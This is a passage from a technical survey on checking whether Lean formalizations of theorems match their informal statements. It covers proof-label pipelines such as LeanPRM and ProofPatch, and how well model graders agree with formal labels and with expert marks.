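Other errors come from Lean's conventions. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines division by zero to give 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. A textbook can correctly say that 1/*x* is never zero, because its readers know that *x* = 0 is excluded, but the direct Lean translation is false because 1/0 = 0 in Lean. The conventions can also make a false claim true. The claim that *a* − *b* ≥ 0 for all natural numbers *a* and *b* is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean if the subtraction is in ℕ.

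The same kind of convention can be much harder to spot in advanced material. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) discusses a textbook statement about a nonempty set of real square matrices that is closed under products and inverses. Such a set must contain the identity matrix. The Lean version looks the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every hypothesis but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

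Another of their examples is a theorem stating that an analytic function *g* has a logarithm exactly when *g* is never zero and a certain condition holds for every loop in its domain. The Lean code introduces a variable for the loop but never uses it in the condition, so the condition always holds. The Lean version therefore implies that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for *g*(*z*) = *z* on the complex plane without 0.

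Lean also fills in details that the writer leaves out, and these can be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 translated a formula for the number of different groups of a certain kind with order *n*. Lean compared the groups using its built-in multiplication on the numbers below *n* instead of each group's own multiplication. As a result, the count in the Lean statement was 1 for every *n*, which is wrong for *n* = 4.

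### How a wrong statement produces a wrong label

Suppose a student tries to prove the extreme value theorem by arguing that *f* is bounded on *K*, so its values have a least upper bound *M*, and therefore *f* equals *M* somewhere. The last step needs a reason, because on the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints, the function *f*(*x*) = *x* has least upper bound 1 but never reaches it. A careful grader rejects the proof. But if the translator works with version C, it can prove the statement in one line, and the student's proof gets the label "correct". The grader's verdict then counts as a false rejection.

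Version B causes the opposite error. No sound Lean proof of it exists, so a student's complete and valid proof fails to formalize. If the pipeline treats that failure as evidence of a mistake, it labels the proof "incorrect", and a grader that accepts the proof appears to have made a false acceptance.

| Formal statement | Written proof | Formal label | Right verdict | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
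| Too weak | Invalid | "correct" | Reject | False rejection |
| Too strong or false | Valid | "incorrect" | Accept | False acceptance |

A wrong formal statement can still lead to the right label, as when a valid proof paired with version C is labeled "correct", though for a bad reason. But even a few wrong labels make a perfect grader look fallible. Suppose that, out of 60 valid and 40 invalid proofs, 3 valid ones are labeled "incorrect" because their formal statements are too strong, and 4 invalid ones are labeled "correct" because their statements are too weak. A grader that judges every proof correctly will seem to reject 4 of 61 "correct" proofs and accept 3 of 39 "incorrect" ones.

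If twenty models attempt the same problem, their proofs all share one formal statement, so a single bad translation can affect all twenty labels. But a reader only has to check that statement carefully once. When Lean checks a proof step by step, each intermediate claim also needs a faithful translation, so there are more statements to check.

### Asking a model

The easiest check is to show a model the English and the Lean and ask whether they match. Zhang and colleagues tested a strict form of this check on 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation only if it compiled and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each rated its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. Three people then reviewed 59 translations that another system, Aristotle, had produced from randomly chosen statements. They did not see the models' ratings. The rule's results matched the majority's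 judgment on 54 of the 59. The reviewers found 44 of the 46 accepted translations faithful, as well as 3 of the 13 rejected ones.

This is the better kind of error when labeling proofs, because rejecting a faithful statement lowers coverage, while accepting an unfaithful one can put a wrong label into the comparison. But because the sample is small, the true share of faithful statements among those accepted could plausibly be as low as 86%.

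Zhang and colleagues also built a GPT-5.2 agent that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. It produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the rule. The reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but failed the rule, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. When GPT-5.2 had only Lean's error messages as a tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number that passed the rule rose only from 45 to 127. Revising a statement until it compiles can make it less faithful to its source, as also happens with proofs.

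Newer translators make far fewer errors. In a single attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the same statements. GPT-5.2, judging alone, rejected 54 of their translations. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and attributed only 4 to real errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested this review method against human labels, it missed about one error in six, and here Opus was reviewing some of its own translations. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, the 19% from Mohammad and Sheikh's pilot is probably too high for a current model working on textbook material.

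As translators improve, a judge's objections become less informative. Let *e* be the share of translations that are unfaithful, *m* the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of faithful ones that it rejects. Among the translations it rejects, the share that are really unfaithful is

> *e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*)

If *m* and *f* are both 10%, then 79% of the statements the judge sets aside are unfaithful when 30% of all translations are, but only 8% when 1% are. With a very good translator, most of the statements set aside will therefore be faithful. According to the review, GPT-5.2 tended to reject correct statements written in an unusual way, so these would be lost more often than other correct statements.

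*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) tested one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, as a judge of whether formal statements are faithful to the original claims. It judged 84.5% of 1,487 statements correctly. The published precision and recall imply that it missed about 13% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged about 20% of the faithful ones. Most of the statements were translations of textbook exercises, and about nine in ten of its objections to those were justified. On 143 statements that the paper calls graduate-level, it flagged 78, of which only 40 were unfaithful.

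This last group comes from the human audits by Zhang and colleagues, and three of their four textbooks are for undergraduates. Those audits included every translation by the GPT-5.2 agent that compiled but failed the two-judge rule, so the group probably contains more disputed cases than a random sample would. The result is better evidence about hard cases than about advanced mathematics. Because the overall figure of 84.5% does not reveal the problem, one should measure a judge's accuracy on the material in question.

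When a judge rejects a statement, the translator can revise it until the judge accepts it. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) analyze such loops in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* and prove that a correct first draft can end up wrong only if some check rejects it, because a draft that passes every check stays as it is. A judge that wrongly rejects many good statements therefore exposes them to harmful revisions. Setting a rejected statement aside, or giving it to a person, avoids this risk but reduces coverage.

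### Proving equivalence with a reference

Some problem collections come with Lean statements that people have checked. When such a statement exists, it is simplest to use it and translate only the proof. One can also use checked statements to test a translator before applying it to other material. Because the translator's statement and the checked one are both in Lean, one can compare them by trying to prove that they are equivalent.

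The natural test is whether each statement implies the other, but this test is far too lenient. The following code, based on an example in Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), *SemantEq*, proves that 5 is prime if and only if the square root of 2 is irrational:

```lean
import Mathlib

example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => by norm_num⟩
```

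Each half of the proof takes one claim as an assumption, leaves it unused (hence the underscore) and proves the other claim directly. Any two provable statements can be proved equivalent this way. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, point out that 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem in this sense. They also tested BEq+, an existing tool that looks for a proof in each direction with a restricted set of tactics, and found that it accepted between 94% and 96% of pairs of unrelated but provable statements. A stronger prover makes this problem worse, because it can prove more statements without using the assumption.

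Li and colleagues respond by limiting the steps that may lead from one statement to the other. They allow four kinds.

- Logical rearrangement, such as listing the hypotheses in a different order.
- Rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library. For example, *x* − *y* = 0 may become *x* = *y*.
- A change of variables, such as replacing a general variable with a particular value.
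- Weakening, such as dropping one half of a claim joined by "and".

Two statements count as equivalent if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second and another chain leads back. The return chain is necessary because the last two kinds of step can lose information. None of the steps lets a prover discard the assumption and start over. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the definition still has a gap. Some library theorems used for rewriting have their own hypotheses, and proving those from the library can bring in unrelated facts. Their programs therefore apply further restrictions and inspect the detailed proof that Lean checks as well as the commands that produced it.

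Li and colleagues compared their search program with BEq+ on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, a collection of textbook exercises with human labels. The program accepted 242 of the 369 equivalent pairs and no others, while BEq+ accepted 228 equivalent pairs and 10 non-equivalent ones. Before this comparison, Li and colleagues had changed 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent, and they had reviewed most of these because their own tools did not accept the pairs. That procedure favors their method. With the original labels, the program still accepted no non-equivalent pairs and found 51.4% of the equivalent ones, compared with 48.8% for BEq+. Its advantage in recall is small with either set of labels.

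Li and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol write the equivalence proofs. Under two of four prompts, it proved both directions for 43 and 45 of 104 pairs that were not equivalent. Lean accepted all of these proofs, but the program that inspects the steps rejected them all. Under the best prompt, the program approved proofs for 330 of 407 equivalent pairs. So a stronger prover can find more equivalent pairs without weakening the test.

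Yu and colleagues' tool, ACE, instead matches hypotheses with hypotheses and conclusions with conclusions, and reports "inconclusive" when it cannot settle a comparison. ACE accepted none of the unrelated pairs that BEq+ wrongly accepted. It also accepted none of the statements in a set where small edits had changed the meaning, while LeanScorer, a model-based judge, accepted 42% of them. The drawback is that ACE does not count "if *P*, then *Q*" and "if not *Q*, then not *P*" as the same claim.

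All of these methods inherit any mistake in the reference. Failing to find a chain of steps also doesn't prove a translation wrong, except where ACE rules out every possible match.

Mohammad and Sheikh tried to check translations without a reference. A model writes test claims, some of which should follow from the original theorem and some of which should not. Lean's automatic tactics then have up to 30 seconds to derive each claim from the translated statement. Each result that differs from the expected one counts against the translation. The table shows the share of wrong statements each method detected with false alarms on about 3% of faithful ones (2% for the first row).

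| Check | Wrong statements detected |
|---|---|
| Does it compile? | 11.4% |
| Can Lean's tactics prove it? | 41.2% |
| Translate it back into English and compare | 58.9% |
| Ask a model judge | 63.3% |
| Derive test claims | 89.6% |

These figures come from the paper's results table; the abstract gives the compilation figure as 41.2%. Mechanical edits produced most of the wrong statements. On 384 model-written translations, the method agreed with expert labels almost as well as two experts agreed with each other.

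The theory behind the method has the same weakness as plain logical equivalence. Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful statement as one that is provably equivalent to an accepted reading of the original. Versions A and C of the extreme value theorem are both provable, so C is faithful by this definition. Likewise, if the prover can prove a true test claim without using the formal statement, the claim follows from any statement, so the method works only while the prover is too weak to do that.

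Mohammad and Sheikh also describe a translation that their method accepts, and they treat the mismatch as a matter of convention. The original theorem says that a group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective. (A homomorphism is a map that respects multiplication, and its kernel is trivial if it sends only the identity to the identity.) The translation replaces groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. The theorem is false for monoids, so the method accepted a false statement. For example, the map that sends a pair (*a*, *b*) of natural numbers to *a* + *b* is a homomorphism that sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

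### Testing the statement in Lean

Some wrong formal statements can be detected without comparing them with the original claim. ProofPatch, the tool by Che and colleagues, runs three tests. It searches for a counterexample to the statement. It replaces the conclusion with `False` and tries to prove the result, which succeeds only if the hypotheses contradict each other. It also removes each hypothesis in turn to check whether the theorem still holds.

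The theorem that *n* − *m* + *m* = *n* for natural numbers with *m* ≤ *n* illustrates the third test. Without the hypothesis *m* ≤ *n*, random testing finds the counterexample *n* = 0, *m* = 1. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so the left side is 0 − 1 + 1 = 1, while the right side is 0. The hypothesis is therefore necessary, and a translation that omitted it would be wrong. A theorem that assumes both *n* < 3 and *n* > 5 fails the second test, because no number satisfies both.

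Che and colleagues ran the tests on 1,527 labeled statements. The tests flagged 47 statements for having a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses, and 45 of these were labeled unfaithful, a precision of 0.96. The other two were translations of a textbook exercise that fail at *n* = 0, which the reference statement excludes, so their human labels look mistaken. Also flagging statements with an unnecessary hypothesis raised the total to 85 and lowered the precision to 0.88, mainly because some faithful statements contain a redundant hypothesis.

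However, the tests detected only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements, because most of the others were consistent and true but didn't state the original claim. Version C of the extreme value theorem would look suspicious only because it holds without any of its hypotheses. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to detect, since trying small numbers refutes it immediately.

These tests suit a labeling pipeline because they take little compute and their positive results are reliable. When a proof of a well-known theorem fails to formalize, the pipeline can try to prove the negation of the formal statement. If it succeeds, the translation is wrong, and the pipeline should not label the written proof "incorrect".

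### Reading by people

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell whether a short statement is right, and Buzzard considers this easy in typical cases. But the statement may depend on definitions that Mathlib lacks. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of additional code when Buzzard wrote. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

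Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement matches the original claim is that Axiom's code proves the statement. This is a good argument against some errors, such as defining one of the groups on the list incorrectly. The real group would then be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. The argument is weaker against an error that adds something to the list, because the theorem would then claim less and could still be proved. For student proofs and most competition problems, Mathlib already has the necessary definitions, so reading the statement is much less work.

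Readers disagree too. In the random sample studied by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on between 76% and 91% of the translations. Majorities also made mistakes, such as approving a statement that is false because it omits the hypothesis *a* ≤ *b*, an error Lean confirmed. Combining human review with the Lean tests is therefore better than relying on either alone.

A reviewer's approval can also go out of date. If someone rewrites a definition that a theorem uses, the theorem's meaning changes even though its text stays the same. ProofPatch records the statement and the project's own definitions behind it in the form that Lean's kernel reads, along with the version of Mathlib, and flags the theorem for a new review when any of these changes. Che and colleagues applied this to 229 revisions of Mathlib files, treating every theorem as approved. Of the 12,898 simulated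 approvals, 118 needed a new review. Comparing only the text of the statements would have missed 78 of those. A collection of labeled proofs used across several versions of Mathlib needs a similar safeguard.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

A formal statement can differ from the original claim when nobody has matched the two in advance, as with OpenAI's October release of 722 papers. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the release, no one had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Buzzard reported that of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Another mathematician, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for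 a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved each main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalizations were incomplete.

The published counts of formalized papers disagree. Buzzard also writes that around 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but his figure of 290 is 40%. On 8 October, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 papers verified in Lean, which is 22% of the papers but 44% of the release's 372 problems. Leech and colleagues gave 42% two days later. The percentages near 45 may therefore refer to problems, not papers. The total may also have grown, since OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised more formalizations as they became available. Neither point fully explains Buzzard's two numbers. The 13% share depends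 only on his counts of 38 and 290.

Anyone who tested graders on these papers and took compiling code as proof that a paper was correct would label about 38 papers correct without basis. Their main theorems may well be true, but the code does not show it, so these papers should have no label. The 38 also include only the most visible kind of mismatch, not statements that resemble the main theorem but omit a hypothesis or use a wrong definition. Buzzard has no reason to expect such errors, but in November he wrote that nobody had yet checked many of the papers systematically.

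The effort needed to check this would vary greatly from paper to paper. One result is the claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so a reader can check it in minutes. A statement that rests on thousands of lines of new definitions could take an expert much longer.

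## How well do model graders agree with labels from Lean?

Researchers used proof assistants to check informal reasoning before anyone used them to test graders. According to the survey *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), the main reason for such checks is that models write so persuasively that readers struggle to tell valid reasoning from subtle errors. In *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024), Jin Peng Zhou and colleagues had a model translate solutions to word problems and competition problems into Isabelle and discarded those that failed the check. *Safe* (2025) checks one step at a time. If a solution rewrites an inequality, for example, a model writes a Lean statement that the old inequality implies the new one.

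*Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) used formal verdicts on whole solutions to choose training examples, and improved a model's accuracy with only 3,508 of them. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) introduced FoVer, which uses Isabelle and the logic solver Z3 to label the steps of formal arguments. It then uses the labels to train process reward models, which grade each step of a solution.

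None of these four systems was made for open-ended proofs. *LeanTutor* (2026) checks students' proofs in Lean step by step. The paper tests the system's feedback on 21 incorrect proofs, all of which the system had translated successfully. A test of graders can't be limited to such proofs, because it also needs labels for proofs that are difficult to translate.

### How LeanPRM labels a proof

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released LeanPRM, a collection of 10,634 informal proofs with labels on 152,005 steps. A model wrote each sentence together with its Lean code, without receiving Lean's response. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an earlier batch. Nearly all the theorems came from two public collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook, and most concern algebra, inequalities or number theory.

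One of the theorems is that for every exponent *k* ≥ 2 and every bound *N*, some natural number *n* greater than *N* divides the sum of the *k*-th powers of its divisors. The table shows the model's attempt, with the prose shortened.

| Step | Prose | Lean | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix a bound *N*. | `intro N` | correct |
| 2 | Try *n* = 1, whose only divisor is 1. | `use 1` | correct |
| 3 | Two things remain to be shown: 1 > *N*, and the divisibility. | `constructor` | correct |
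| 4 | Derive 1 > *N* by direct evaluation. | `exact absurd rfl (by decide)` | incorrect |
| 5 | The sum of the *k*-th powers is 1, and 1 divides 1. | `simp [Nat.divisors_one]` | incorrect |

Lean accepts step 2 because trying a number is not a false claim. It rejects step 4 because 1 is not greater than every *N*. Step 5 is true, but LeanPRM counts the first failing step and every step after it as incorrect. A human marker might reasonably have put the error at step 2, because the number chosen there could never work.

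The full text of step 4 states that the inequality need not hold and describes the step as "the weak point of this attempted construction". Such remarks make the error easier to spot. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed incorrect proofs whose failing step contained words such as "unjustified" or "invalid", but this wording passed the filter.

After Lean runs, a second model call reads the theorem, the steps and Lean's messages. If the code compiled, the model checks that the prose describes the same mathematics. If the code failed, the model decides whether the error is mathematical or formal. It may correct a formal error, such as a misplaced parenthesis, once, as long as the mathematics doesn't change. It can also discard the proof, for example if the prose and the code don't match. In the example, it attributed the failure to the mathematics and chose the category "invalid inequality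 bound".

*Magenta* (Leang, Li et al., 2026) uses the same kind of decision for a different purpose. Its system solves competition problems and tries to prove each answer in Lean. When Lean rejects a proof, a model decides whether to redo the mathematics or only the code. In one problem, the first solution gave π⁷ instead of π⁶, so the system had to redo the mathematics. A wrong decision wastes an attempt in Magenta, whereas in LeanPRM it can put a wrong label into the data.

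The procedure gave labels to 13,940 of the roughly 17,800 theorems, and 10,634 remained after all the filtering. Its coverage was therefore about 60%.

The two main sources also differ in how often their proofs are correct. NuminaMath-LEAN, from which the researchers took harder problems, supplied 3,978 of the 4,264 incorrect proofs, while Lean-Workbook supplied 4,787 of the 6,370 correct ones. A grader that called every NuminaMath proof incorrect and every Lean-Workbook proof correct, without reading any of them, would match the label on 84% of the proofs from these sources. In training, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues balanced the two labels within each source, so a model gains nothing by guessing from the source.

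### How many of the labels are wrong?

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit the labels twice without showing it the labels. No person checked them. In the first audit, Opus 5 looked for the first incorrect step in each of 100 proofs and gave a usable answer for 99. It found an error in 1 of the 52 proofs labeled "correct" and no error in 20 of the 47 labeled "incorrect".

The second audit helps explain this difference. The second model call had sorted the failures into ten classes, six for mathematical mistakes and four for failures of the formalization. For the audit, Opus 5 judged 30 flagged steps from each of the four formalization classes (the first four rows of the table) and each of the two most common mathematical classes (the last two rows).

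| Recorded reason for the failure | Steps judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Misused automation | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

Opus 5 thus judged between 77% and 93% of the flagged steps in the formal classes to be sound. One proof with such a step shows that if *d* divides *n*, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. It writes *n* as *dk* and uses the fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*ᵐ − *y*ᵐ, with *x* = 2ᵈ, *y* = 1 and *m* = *k*. The argument is valid, but the Lean code named the library theorem in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept. The model recorded this as a misapplied theorem, so the proof received the label "incorrect".

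Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues responded by removing every proof whose first failure was in a formal class, about 36% of the incorrect proofs. They kept proofs whose first failure was in a mathematical class, although Opus 5 had judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two such classes it audited. They think most of these steps are sound, but their code failed for formal reasons and the second model misclassified them.

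The two audited mathematical classes make up about half of the proofs labeled "incorrect" that survived the filter. If 43% of their labels are wrong, then about 22% of all the remaining "incorrect" labels are wrong, even if the other four mathematical classes contain no mistakes. This rough estimate from the published figures relies on Opus 5's judgments of 60 steps. It may be too high, because the last step of an unfinished proof can be sound. Opus 5 would then call the step sound, but the proof would still deserve the label "incorrect".

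The label "correct" seems to be wrong much less often. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also searched the Lean code for `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Among the proofs labeled "correct", they found it in one training proof and no test proofs.

### The scores of four commercial models

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set aside 200 proofs for testing, 100 labeled correct and 100 labeled incorrect, and named the set LeanPRM-Bench. They had chosen the proofs before they introduced the filter, and 30 of those labeled incorrect had failed for formal reasons. They replaced these 30 with proofs whose first recorded failure was mathematical.

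A grader reads the theorem and its prose proof, labels every step, and gives an overall verdict. Its score is the share of proofs on which every step label is right. For the five-step proof above, the grader has to label steps 1 to 3 correct and steps 4 and 5 incorrect. A grader that puts the first error at step 2 rightly rejects the proof but gets no credit, just like a grader that accepts every step. Readers therefore can't calculate false acceptance or false rejection rates from this score.

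When the researchers trained their own graders, they used a more forgiving formula:

> *r* = 0.7 × *R* + 0.3 × *V*

*V* is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof that contains an error, *R* is the share of correct steps that the grader labels correct, times the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a valid proof, *R* is 1 only if the grader labels every step correct. The grader that puts the error at step 2 recognizes one of the three correct steps and both incorrect steps, so *R* is 1/3 and *r* is about 0.53. A grader that accepts every step of a flawed proof gets 0.

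The table gives average scores over three runs. The last column shows results on IMO-GradingBench, which was published with *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* and contains about 1,000 olympiad-level proofs graded by human experts. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, before and after training it on two sets of labels.

| Grader | LeanPRM-Bench, all step labels right | IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy |
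|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on LeanPRM | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2% | 53.8% |

On LeanPRM-Bench, a grader that called every step of every proof correct would score 50%, because it would get all 100 correct proofs right. The four commercial models score much higher, but even the best disagrees with the labels on about one proof in five. Wrong labels could account for some of this disagreement. If 22% of the "incorrect" labels in LeanPRM-Bench were wrong, the rate estimated above for the whole collection, a perfect grader would score only about 89%.

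### The 26 proofs that all four models mislabeled

On 26 of the 200 proofs, none of the four commercial models matched the label in the run that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues examined. They do not report asking mathematicians whether the models or the labels were right. If all 26 labels were wrong, correcting them could raise Opus 5's score from about 80% to about 93%. They published two of the 26 proofs, and the label on one looks doubtful.

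That proof is for an olympiad problem, which is to show that any 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. The proof classifies each number by whether the exponent of each of the nine primes below 26 is even or odd, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a perfect square.

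Step 5 is the claim that a set of *n* such numbers contains at least (*n* − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. The text describes a valid induction for this. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a pattern. Removing that pair leaves two fewer numbers, and the proof repeats this until at most 512 are left. But Lean failed at this step, so the label puts the first error there, and according to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, the text doesn't justify the count.

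The written argument does go wrong at the next step, step 6, which replaces the pairs with the set of square roots of their products and treats the number of roots as the number of pairs. Different pairs can have the same root. For example, 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². The gap is easy to fix, since the product of those four numbers is already 6⁴. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first flagged an error at step 6, while Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof. Opus 5 and Sol seem to have located the error correctly, but they received no more credit than the two models that missed it.

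The other proof must show that the sum of several quadratic polynomials has two distinct zeros. It derives an inequality, introduces the letter *S* for a sum in step 19, and stops. LeanPRM marks step 19 incorrect because the proof is unfinished, while all four commercial models mark all nineteen steps correct.

The proof is clearly incomplete, so a grader that accepted it as a whole would be wrong. But introducing *S* is not a mistake, so a careful reader could approve each step, reject the proof for stopping early, and still fail under this scoring. The graders' instructions included a rule that all steps after an error count as incorrect, but no rule for labeling the last step of an unfinished proof.

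A version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers trained for longer, partly on LeanPRM, labeled 8 of the 26 proofs exactly. This does not show that it is better at mathematics, because it had learned the labeling rules from thousands of examples. It was also wrong on 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial models labeled correctly. One of those 12 proofs relies on a false algebraic identity. All four commercial models identified the error, but the trained model accepted the proof.

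### Comparing formal labels with expert marks

Experts gave full marks to about 30% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted only those proofs as valid. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of valid proofs that a grader accepts and the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. A grader that accepts every proof scores 50%, whatever the mix of proofs. Fable 5.1's balanced accuracy is 85.4%, so its false acceptance and false rejection rates average 14.6%. For Sonnet 5, the two rates average 19.3%.

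The average can hide a large difference between the two rates. The model trained on PRM800K, the collection of human step labels, accepted about 79% of the proofs and had a balanced accuracy of 57%. These figures imply a false acceptance rate of about 75% and a false rejection rate of about 11%.

The two tests rank the commercial models differently. Opus 5 comes first on the Lean labels but third on the expert marks, behind Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sonnet 5 comes last on both. The gaps are only a few points, and the tests use different proofs and measures, so the change in order is weak evidence about the labels. Opus 5 may also have had a slight advantage on LeanPRM-Bench, because the researchers used its judgments to decide which classes of failure to remove.

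After training on LeanPRM, the small model scored higher than Sonnet 5 on the Lean labels and about as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 14 points below Sonnet 5 on the expert marks. A good score on LeanPRM-Bench can therefore come partly from learning how LeanPRM assigns labels. A fair comparison would exclude graders trained on labels from the same procedure, or report their results separately.

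Still, the Lean labels contain information about what experts think. Training on them raised the small model's balanced accuracy on IMO-GradingBench from 53.8% to 66.4%, while equally long training on PRM800K's human labels raised it only to 57.0%. Part of this difference may come from the type of data rather than the formal labels, because LeanPRM consists of proofs and PRM800K of short solutions with final answers. Separating the two effects would require training another model on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, which the researchers have not done.

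The practical gain was also modest. When the LeanPRM-trained model chose one of 16 sampled proofs of the same problem, it chose a proof with full marks 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

#### What counts as a missing reason

Graders and labels can disagree even when both are right about the mathematics, because they are based on different standards for how much justification a proof needs. Suppose a proof states without a reason that *n*² + *n* is even. The claim is true, since *n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1) and one of those factors must be even. Many readers would accept the step, but a strict marker would count the missing reason as an error.

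LeanPRM follows the strict rule and marks the first step that lacks justification. ProcessBench is a collection of solutions in which people marked the first error, counting a missing reason as an error only if it affected the validity of the solution. When a step is true but unsupported, a grader that follows LeanPRM's rule should mark an error earlier than the ProcessBench label does.

This may explain why training on LeanPRM hardly helped on ProcessBench. The small model's score, which combines its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, rose from 74.3 to 74.9, while training on PRM800K raised it to 83.0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the different rules account for most of this gap. In one long training run, the model objected too early in 158, then 236, then 379 of 3,400 test solutions. But the training data changed during the run, and nobody has checked whether the early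 objections concern true but unsupported steps. PRM800K also had an advantage because its solutions resemble those in ProcessBench.

When a grader's use is known, the label should follow the standard of that use. A teacher who expects students to prove that *n*² + *n* is even needs the strict rule, but a journal referee normally does not. If a study reports only that a grader disagrees with Lean, readers cannot tell whether the grader missed an error or accepted an obvious step.

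### Proofs written without Lean in mind

The main limitation of LeanPRM is that one model wrote the prose and the code together. The model was told to write a separate sentence for each Lean step, and the result often reads like a commentary on code. For example, the proof about 1,985 numbers opens with a sentence few mathematicians would write, which says that classical reasoning is used to decide whether two things are equal. Nobody had to work out what an author meant or fill in skipped steps, and the only mistakes are those that Claude models make. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how graders would compare with formal labels on exam scripts or journal papers.

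A direct test would apply the five steps described earlier to proofs that people or models wrote without Lean in mind. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this. FaithSieve, by Wang and colleagues, comes close in some respects, but it used formal evidence to help a grader and took its labels from experts.

Gonzalez and colleagues considered Lean when they designed QEDBench but chose expert marks for two reasons. A model can prove a formal statement that is weaker than the original claim, and it takes an expert to notice. The models of the time also had trouble writing Lean proofs at university level, so the benchmark would have measured their skill with Lean more than their skill as graders. The first reason still applies, but the second is much weaker now that models formalize entire research papers.

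Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that benchmarks like QEDBench measure the wrong thing. Once a proof is formalized, Lean can check it, and a judge only has to decide whether the formal theorem is the intended one. This is a good argument when the goal is to find out whether a theorem is true. It does not cover a student who wants to know whether her own argument works, because a translator may have proved the theorem in another way. Graders are also still needed where formalizing every proof would be too slow or expensive. In those cases, formalizing a sample can help determine how far to trust the grader on the rest.

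*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing study, but it tests a formal check against experts, without a separate grader. Its system reads a student's typed or handwritten proof, translates each small step into Lean, and reports the result in ordinary language. The researchers observed 23 students from an undergraduate course working on problems in linear algebra and optimization. Two researchers who knew the course judged the proofs, and the instructor settled disagreements.

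The students submitted 137 proofs. The experts found 56 fully correct, 57 with at least one error, and 24 correct as far as they went but incomplete. LeanSide rarely accepted a flawed or incomplete proof, but it wrongly rejected 27% of the correct ones, reporting an error in 11 of the 56 and marking another 4 incomplete. Many of the 137 proofs were revisions made after reading the system's feedback, so they are not independent tests.

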